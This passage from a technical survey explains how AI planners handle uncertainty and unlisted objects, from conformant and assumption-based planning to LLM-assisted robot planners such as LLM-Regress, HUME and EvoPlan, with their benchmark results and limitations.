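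The simplest translation never produces a plan that could fail, but it misses some plans that would work because it can't reason by cases. Suppose the box is in room A or room B, and the goal is to have it in room B. The robot can sweep room A, which moves the box to room B if it was in room A and otherwise leaves it alone, so one sweep always achieves the goal. But the translation records neither location as known, so the planner can't establish that the box will be in room B after the sweep.

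Palacios and Geffner solve this by adding conditional knowledge. The fact KL/t means that if t was true at the start, then L is true now. For the goal L = in(box, B), the planner keeps track of both possibilities:

| Assumption about the start | Is the goal known to hold before the sweep? | Is it known to hold after the sweep? |
|---|---|---|
| The box was in room A | no | yes |
| The box was in room B | yes | yes |

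One of the two assumptions must be correct. Since the goal holds after the sweep in both cases, an extra "merge" action lets the planner conclude that the box is in room B. The merge is only a step in the reasoning, so the program removes it before the robot carries out the plan.

The planner could make a separate assumption for every possible starting state, but with 20 boxes that could each be in either room, it would need 1,048,576 assumptions. If the boxes don't affect one another, it can consider each box separately and needs only 40, two per box. Palacios and Geffner define a problem's "conformant width" as a measure of how many uncertainties a planner has to consider together. The translation grows exponentially with the width, but the width is small in most standard test problems. Their planner, T0, performed best in the conformant section of the 2006 International Planning Competition.

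Planning remains hard in theory even after the translation, because a problem with many interdependent uncertainties still becomes an enormous classical problem. The method is also designed for problems in which only the starting state is uncertain, though Palacios and Geffner discuss extending it to unpredictable actions.

### Planning on explicit assumptions

Insisting on a conformant plan, one that works in every possible case, can lead to a bad plan. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Davis-Mendelow, Baier and McIlraith give the example of someone planning the trip home from the office who can't find out whether the subway is running. The only conformant plan is to walk all the way. Most people would assume the subway is running and take it.

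Their planner produces a list of assumptions and a sequence of actions. The plan must reach the goal in every case that fits the assumptions, and at least one such case must be possible. For the trip home, the planner assumes that the subway is running, and the actions are to walk to the station, take the subway and walk home from the other station.

A planner that can assume anything might assume that the traveller is already at home. The designer therefore specifies which facts the planner may assume, and can give each assumption a cost. If it is raining, assuming that the subway is running should cost much less than assuming that the road is dry enough for a bicycle. In the version that Davis-Mendelow and colleagues tested, the planner could not assume facts mentioned in the goal unless the designer said otherwise.

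The designer's choice of which unknown facts about the starting state the planner may assume also affects how hard the problem is. If the planner may assume none of them, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, like conformant planning. If it may assume all of them, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning, because the planner can choose one complete starting state and plan from there.

Choosing a complete starting state can require many unnecessary assumptions. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues compared this simple method with their own planner, A0, which extends Palacios and Geffner's translation and adds assumptions only as it needs them. In one delivery problem with uncertain roads and fuel levels, the simple method made 92 assumptions and A0 made 2. In a storage problem, both made 4, but A0 took 1.8 seconds and the simple method took 125 seconds.

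A0 did badly on problems that involve locks, keys and the places where the keys might be, because these uncertainties depend on one another. On one such problem, A0 took about 37 seconds and the simple method took 0.04, although A0 made only 3 assumptions compared with 13 for the simple method. On the next larger problem, A0 could not produce a translation.

The tests also show that avoiding assumptions can make a plan much longer. In one problem about collecting coins whose locations were uncertain, the planner found a plan of length 8 that relied on five assumptions. When the designers weighted each assumption ten times as heavily as an ordinary action, it found a plan of length 31 with no assumptions.

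For the box robot, an assumption-based plan could be "assume that the door is not locked, and push". The robot would do what it did under the closed-world assumption, but the plan now lists the unlocked door as an assumption. Someone can therefore check the lock before the robot starts, or the designer can penalize that assumption enough that the planner prefers turning the key. The planner can list only assumptions that its description has terms for, so it still can't list the assumption that the door is not bolted.

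## Planning with unlisted objects and actions

A planner that keeps belief states or lists its assumptions still needs a term for everything it is unsure about. The box robot's planner can represent doubt about the lock because its description includes the door and the word "locked", but it can't represent doubt about an unlisted box or a button whose effect nobody has described. XII could discover new files only because its designer had described the commands that list them.

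Robots in homes and damaged buildings constantly encounter unlisted things. An unlisted object is easier to handle than a new property or action effect, because the planner can often describe it with terms it already has. New properties and action effects require new terms, which the systems that attempt to handle them now mostly get from large language models.

### Placeholders for people nobody has seen

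*Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot that has to reach the end of a corridor by a deadline in a search-and-rescue exercise. While the robot is on its way, its human teammates learn that injured people may be in the rooms along the corridor, and they give it a second goal of reporting where those people are.

The robot's planner, SapaReplan, makes the closed-world assumption, and its description includes no people. If "report every injured person" were an ordinary goal, domain closure would make it true from the start, and the robot would drive past all the doors. In the same way, "every box is in room B" was true for a planner that had missed the box behind the sofa.

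Talamadupula and colleagues therefore introduced the open-world quantified goal, in which a person specifies what kind of object might turn up and what the robot should do about it. Their example has five parts:

- The robot should consider every zone of the building.
- In each zone, it should look for humans.
- The question is closed for a zone once the robot has looked there.
- Any human it is looking for is injured and in that zone.
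- Reporting such a person earns a reward of 100, but the robot may skip this goal.

When the robot's sensors detect a doorway, the system adds a room behind it to the planner's map, with a path in and out. It also adds a placeholder object for an injured person who may be in the room, and a goal to report that person. The planner can treat the placeholder like any listed object and plan to enter the room, look around and make a report.

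The robot receives the plan only up to and including the step where it looks. After it looks, the system removes the placeholder and its goal, and the planner makes a new plan from whatever the robot found.

In the tests, a green box stood for an injured person and a blue box for a healthy one. The first of three rooms contained a green box, the second a blue box and the third nothing. Talamadupula and colleagues made 16 runs, varying the deadline, the cost of actions, the reward for reporting, and whether the reporting goal was optional. With the shorter deadline, the robot had time for only one room. It entered that room in all but two of the runs. In those two, reporting was optional and earned no reward, so the planner ignored the reporting goal.

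This method is optimistic because the planner acts as if every room held an injured person. It weighs the full reward against the cost of going in, however unlikely it is that anyone is there. After one look, it treats the room as fully searched, so its plans could leave out someone lying behind a desk.

It also leaves only the list of objects open. Someone still has to specify that people may be in rooms and may be injured, and the robot's actions have only the effects the designer wrote down.

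### Actions that assume a fact

A robot can also use general knowledge to reason about unlisted objects. *Robot Task Planning and Explanation in Open and Uncertain Worlds* (Hanheide et al., 2017) describes a mobile robot with three layers of knowledge. The bottom layer contains facts about particular things, such as a room the robot has mapped. The middle layer contains commonsense knowledge, such as which objects people usually keep in kitchens. The top layer contains diagnostic knowledge, which the robot uses to explain why a plan failed.

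Their planner could include assumptive actions in a plan. An assumptive action adds a fact to what the planner accepts, for instance that there is a cereal box in the kitchen, without changing anything in the world. The rest of the plan can then rely on that fact. If the robot finds no cereal, it can look for an explanation in the top layer and then check that explanation.

In the assumption-based plans of Davis-Mendelow and colleagues, the designer listed the facts the planner could assume. Here the robot's commonsense layer supplies the candidate assumptions, which can concern objects the robot has never seen.

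Liu, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2025), in *Open-World Planning via Lifted Regression with LLM-Inferred Affordances for Embodied Agents*, group this system with others that solve a "closed" sub-problem and plan again when new information arrives. They criticize this approach because the designer has to define in advance every type of object and what the robot can do with it, and because the planner has trouble telling which of these objects matter for the goal.

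Large language models offered a way to avoid writing all of this by hand. In *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds* (2022), Ding and colleagues present an early example, a system called COWP. When something unforeseen blocks a plan that normally works, COWP adds common sense from a language model to the robot's knowledge about actions.

### Working backwards to what the robot must find

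Liu and colleagues' system, LLM-Regress, doesn't need a list of objects because it searches backwards from the goal. Most classical planners search forwards, trying actions on the listed objects and seeing what results. If the list contains a plate but nothing that could clean it, a forward planner can't find a plan for cleaning the plate.

A backward planner asks what would have to be true just before the last action. Let s be a set of conditions that must hold after action a. The conditions that must hold before a are

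(s − add list of a) ∪ precondition of a

The planner considers only actions that add something in s and delete nothing in it. This step, called regression, runs a STRIPS operator in reverse, removing what the action would achieve and inserting what it requires.

Suppose the goal is to have a clean plate. The robot has two actions. It can pick up anything that is possible to pick up, and it can clean whatever it is holding with anything suitable for cleaning it. Write p for the plate and y for the thing that cleans it, without deciding yet which objects these are:

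| Point in the plan | Conditions that must hold |
|---|---|
| At the end | p is a plate, p is clean |
| Before cleaning p with y | p is a plate, the robot is holding p, y can clean p |
| Before picking up p | p is a plate, the robot can pick up p, y can clean p |

The last row lists what the robot has to find: a plate it can pick up and something that can clean that plate. The planner has produced a plan template, and the robot fills in the names of suitable objects as it finds them.

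Whether y can clean p is an affordance, the roboticists' term for a fact about what an agent can do with an object. LLM-Regress gets affordances from a language model only as needed. If the robot is holding a plate and has seen a table, an apple and a sink, the system queries the model for which of these can clean the plate. When the model outputs "sink", the template is complete. If the cleaning then fails, the system deletes the affordance and records that it was wrong.

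In one test, the task was to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. The robot wandered around the kitchen, looking at stove burners, shelves and cabinets, until it saw an egg on a countertop. The language model picked the microwave, which the robot had passed long before, to heat the egg. The robot then took the egg, heated it and put it in the garbage can.

Liu and colleagues tested LLM-Regress in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent reads short descriptions of what it sees and responds with text commands. There are 134 tasks, and the agent has 50 steps for each. With 125 types of object, there are about 93,750 possible affordances. All the systems in the comparison used the same language model, GPT-4o:

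| System | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Regress | 95% | 500 |
| ReAct, in which the language model alternates between reasoning and acting, with worked examples | 70% | 40,000 |
| Forward planner with affordances from the language model | 35% | 4,000 |
| Language model choosing actions directly | 21% | 1,000 |

The forward planner did badly even though Liu and colleagues gave it a complete list of objects and their locations. It needed a long list of all the relevant affordances before it could start, and errors in the affordance list often left it without a workable plan. LLM-Regress queried only the affordances its plan depended on.

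LLM-Regress relies on the language model's guesses for much of the information it needs. It solved every ALFWorld task when Liu and colleagues replaced the guesses with perfect information, and 12% of the tasks when they left out affordances, so that any action seemed possible with any object.

### When the goal and the actions use different words

Backward search still requires the goal and the operators to use the same terms. If someone asks for heated bread and the only relevant operator makes bread "toasted", an ordinary planner won't match the operator to the goal. *Natural Language PDDL (NL-PDDL) for Open-world Goal-oriented Commonsense Regression Planning* (Liu, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by writing conditions and effects in ordinary language.

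For the bread, the reasoning would go like this:

1. The planner starts from the goal that some bread is heated.
2. It looks for an action whose effect implies part of the goal. A language model judges that toasted bread is heated bread, so toasting qualifies.
3. The planner replaces "heated" with whatever toasting requires, such as having the bread and a toaster at hand.
4. It repeats this for the new conditions.
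5. The conditions that remain are what the robot has to observe before it can act.

The implication in the second step holds in only one direction. If the goal were toasted bread, warming the bread in a microwave would not be enough. So NL-PDDL needs more from the language model than a list of similar words.

The planner reasons about "some bread" instead of every slice in the building, so the time and memory it needs do not depend on the number of objects. This is a considerable advantage over planners that list every possible action on every object.

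*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces NL-PDDL's results for comparison with its own system. NL-PDDL solved 94% of the 134 ALFWorld tasks when the goal and the actions used the same words, and 91% when they used different ones (such as "hot" and "heated"). But it solved only 70% of a set of toy-block problems in which the planner had complete information, and it could not solve problems that needed more than about 10 steps before its time limit ran out. Searching backwards removes the need for a list of objects, but the number of possible action sequences still grows with the length of the plan.

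### Guesses that the robot has to test

LLM-Regress detects a wrong affordance when an action fails, but some wrong guesses cause no failure that a robot would notice. For example, a robot that assumes a fish burger is chicken can still heat and serve it without difficulty.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, designed a system called HUME that treats such guesses as hypotheses and plans to test them. It makes hypotheses about which objects exist, what attributes they have and what actions do to them. Each comes with the facts to add to the model if it is true and the conditions under which the robot can check it:

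| Hypothesis | When the robot can check it |
|---|---|
| There is a plate in the fridge. | The robot is at the fridge, and the fridge is open. |
| That plate is orange. | The robot is holding the plate. |
| Pressing this button turns on the kitchen light. | The robot is in the kitchen. |

The second hypothesis depends on the first, since there is no point in asking about the colour of a plate that doesn't exist.

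Suppose someone asks the robot for a hot veggie burger at a desk. HUME works in a loop:

1. A language model translates the request into a formal goal: some object is a burger, is veggie, is hot, and is at a desk.
2. The system compares this goal with the robot's model. The model contains no burger, and no terms for "veggie" or "hot".
3. The language model sorts the missing terms. "Veggie" is a fixed attribute, while "hot" can result from an action. It then proposes hypotheses, such as that there is a burger in the fridge and that the microwave makes things hot.
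4. A classical planner adds the hypotheses to its description and finds a plan that includes steps for checking them.
5. The robot carries out the plan. If a check fails, the system records the failure, the language model proposes something else, and the planner starts again.

The classical planner is Fast Downward, a widely used program that needs a complete description, so Xiao and colleagues had to represent uncertainty through action costs. An ordinary action has a cost of 1, but the same action has a cost of 10 if it involves an object with an unchecked hypothesis. Fast Downward therefore tends to produce plans that check a hypothesis before relying on it.

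The planner considers only the outcome in which a check succeeds, because a false hypothesis can't help to reach the goal. If the check fails, the system makes a new plan. This avoids branching plans, but the planner doesn't prepare in advance for a check to fail.

In one test, a real robot had to bring a zero-sugar drink to a table. The language model predicted that the drink was in the refrigerator. The robot opened it, picked up a can and turned the can in front of its camera to photograph four sides. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, classified the can as the ordinary version. HUME then predicted that the drink was on the kitchen island. The robot went there, put down the first can, picked up another and confirmed that it was the right one.

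Another task included turning off the living-room light. The robot pressed one of two switches, went into the living room and found the light still on. HUME revised its hypothesis, and the second switch worked.

A different robot had to set a microwave to defrost food for 40 seconds. The operator for the "increase" button listed no effect on the time, because nobody had described one. HUME's initial guess was 10 seconds per press. After a press, the display showed an increase of 5 seconds, so the system corrected the effect and used the new value to set the time.

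Xiao and colleagues compared three ways to use guesses: none at all, guesses that the planner accepts as facts, and guesses that it has to check. They tried each with Fast Downward and with a language model as the planner. The settings were a toy-block world with machines whose effects the robot had to discover, simulated homes with an average of 52 objects, and a real home:

| Setting | Planner | No guesses | Guesses as facts | Guesses to check |
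|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and machines | Language model | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| Blocks and machines | Fast Downward | 0% | 42% | 87% |
| Simulated homes | Language model | 31% | 49% | 57% |
| Simulated homes | Fast Downward | 0% | 65% | 82% |
| Real home | Language model | 27% | 27% | 87% |
| Real home | Fast Downward | 0% | 27% | 93% |

Without guesses, Fast Downward solved nothing, because every goal required something missing from its description. The difference between the last two columns is more informative. In the real home, the researchers had placed similar objects, such as a fish burger and a chicken burger, around the rooms, and a planner that accepted its first guess usually brought the wrong one.

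The real-home figures come from only 15 runs for each method, so 93% means 14 successes. To measure the planning, the researchers repeated failed movements and put dropped objects back by hand, so a robot working alone would do worse.

### Proposing a plan and checking it

EvoPlan relies more on the language model, which proposes a whole plan. A separate program called VAL then checks the plan against a PDDL description. If the plan fails, VAL identifies the first action that can't be carried out and the condition that isn't met, and the language model tries to repair the plan. The system keeps a population of candidate plans and continues from the better ones.

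A valid plan scores 1. If only the first k of a plan's n actions can be carried out, it scores

0.1 + 0.7 × k/n

In one toy-block problem, the first candidate plan failed after 3 of its 10 actions and scored 0.31. All 16 actions in the second could be carried out, but they didn't reach the goal, so it scored 0.80. The third failed after 9 of its 14 actions. The fourth was valid and had 8 actions.

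For open worlds, EvoPlan starts with a description of the objects the robot has seen. If the goal requires an object missing from the description, the robot explores, and the language model suggests where the object is likely to be. The system then rebuilds the description with whatever the robot has found and resumes planning. If the goal and the actions use different words, the language model makes one translation table for the task and rewrites the goal.

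Nukapotula and colleagues tested EvoPlan on the same 134 ALFWorld tasks with three language models that anyone can download. It solved 130 to 132 tasks (97% to 98.5%), whether or not the vocabularies matched.

These results are better than NL-PDDL's, but they don't show that a language model plans better than a classical planner. Fast Downward solved every ALFWorld task when the initial description was complete and the vocabularies matched. EvoPlan solved 90.3% of those tasks with one of its language models. Nukapotula and colleagues acknowledge that Fast Downward is as good or better in such cases, and costs less to run.

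In the open-world tests with mismatched vocabularies, Fast Downward solved all 59 tasks whose goals used terms from the action descriptions, and none of the 75 whose goals used other terms. EvoPlan had a translation table for those 75 tasks, and Fast Downward did not. A correct table would turn them into ordinary planning problems of the kind Fast Downward solves reliably. EvoPlan's advantage may therefore come mostly from the translation and the exploration, and little from the evolving population. On one set of toy-block problems, a simple loop that repaired a single plan solved more problems than the population did, although its plans were longer.

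The ALFWorld tests also left out much of the difficulty a real robot faces, because the simulator identified for EvoPlan which objects were present and what it could do with them. In a more realistic simulation with a camera-based detector, the robot found an object at an unknown location in four of five trials. When the description listed no objects in advance, the robot completed three of five trials. The failures came from the navigation software, not from invalid plans.

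### Wrong guesses

Language models make good guesses about kitchens, but a planner that relies on them can inherit their mistakes. When Liu and colleagues sorted LLM-Regress's failures by cause, wrong affordances accounted for 22% of failures in ALFWorld, 35% in a version with more varied affordances, and 51% in tasks that involved stacking objects on a table. The system failed on few tasks overall, so these errors caused failures in roughly 1, 6 and 9 of every hundred tasks, respectively.

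The language model occasionally guessed an affordance that agreed with common sense but that the simulator didn't allow. In those cases, the simulator's model was the closed one, and a robot in a real kitchen might have succeeded.

Checking a guess reduces the risk, but the check can be wrong too. In the burger task, HUME's robot sometimes picked up the fish burger and classified it as chicken. The robot's grip could also cause this kind of mistake. If it held a remote control from below, its hand could hide the red button from the camera. Once the system accepts a false hypothesis, it adds the hypothesis to its model as a fact, and nothing then prompts the planner to check it again.

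HUME also assumes that a hypothesis is true if the language model proposes no way to test it. One example that Xiao and colleagues give the model is the hypothesis that a toaster toasts whatever is on it, with no test attached. That assumption is safe for most toasters, but the planner would treat a much less safe one the same way.

Some guesses are dangerous to test. Pressing a light switch to see what it does is harmless, but pressing an unlabelled button on a machine might start a blade. The man with the two doors faces the same danger, because he can only find out what is behind a door by opening it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their system may be too optimistic where risk matters. They treat each hypothesis as true, false or unknown, without a probability, because they don't think language models can yet estimate probabilities reliably.

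HUME also never concludes that a task is impossible. If there is no chicken burger in the house, the robot keeps forming new hypotheses until it reaches a fixed limit on attempts. The softbot had the same difficulty with cheap flights, and could stop early only where it had a record that its information was complete.

### A closed description as a draft

One can view these systems as using a closed model provisionally. The planner treats its description as complete while it searches for a plan, and the system rewrites the description when the plan fails.

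This fits EvoPlan well, since it rebuilds its planning problem every time the robot discovers something relevant. It also fits the search-and-rescue robot, whose placeholders last until the robot looks into a room. In HUME, the draft contains objects that may not exist, and Fast Downward plans with them as if they did.

HUME even uses the closed-world assumption to represent doubt. A hypothesis counts as unchecked unless the description has an entry marking it as true. Palacios and Geffner's translation similarly used missing entries to represent missing knowledge. The assumption also applies to ordinary facts. The robot can open a refrigerator only if it is "not open", and the planner assumes the door is closed if the description has no entry about it.

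The reading fits LLM-Regress and NL-PDDL less well. They can plan without assuming that the list of objects is complete, because the plan refers to "some plate" and not to a particular one. They therefore have no closed list to discard, but they still make the STRIPS assumption about what an action changes.

The word "draft" also suggests that everything is open to revision, and most of the description isn't:

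| System | What it can add or change during a task | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Search-and-rescue planner (2010) | rooms and possible victims | types of object, properties, actions and their effects |
| LLM-Regress (2025) | objects of any type, and what the robot can do with them | actions, kinds of affordance, text observations |
| NL-PDDL (2026) | relevant objects, and links between the words in goals and actions | the set of actions |
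| HUME (2026) | objects, attributes and some action effects | physical skills, sensors, a map of the furniture, goals in formal logic |
| EvoPlan (2026) | objects, and links between the words in goals and actions | actions and their effects |

HUME has the longest list of things it can change, but its robot still has only six skills: navigating, picking up, placing, opening, closing and triggering. It can learn that triggering a certain switch turns off a light, but it can't learn to unscrew the bulb. Its object detector also recognises only a finite set of object types.

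A language model can draft the operators too. *PDDL-ART* (2026) presents a system that uses a vision-language model to turn a demonstration into a PDDL description of the task. The first drafts were nearly always usable for easy tasks but often invalid for complex ones, and automatic checks of their syntax and meaning made more of them usable. Such checks can find an operator that uses an undefined term, but they would have much more trouble finding a well-formed operator that leaves out an effect, like the push that doesn't mention the vase.

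The other difficulty with the reading is that a system rewrites its draft only when it detects a reason to. HUME looks for things that the goal mentions and the model lacks. If the goal is to have the box in room B, the box robot's model already contains the box and the room, so HUME would probably form no hypothesis about the lock. It would send the robot to push the box, and would reconsider only after the box hit the door. If the door were open, the box would reach room B and satisfy the goal, so the system would have no reason to add a vase to its model. Xiao and colleagues hope to let the robot learn missing concepts from its failures as well as from its instructions, but in this case it would not have recorded a failure.
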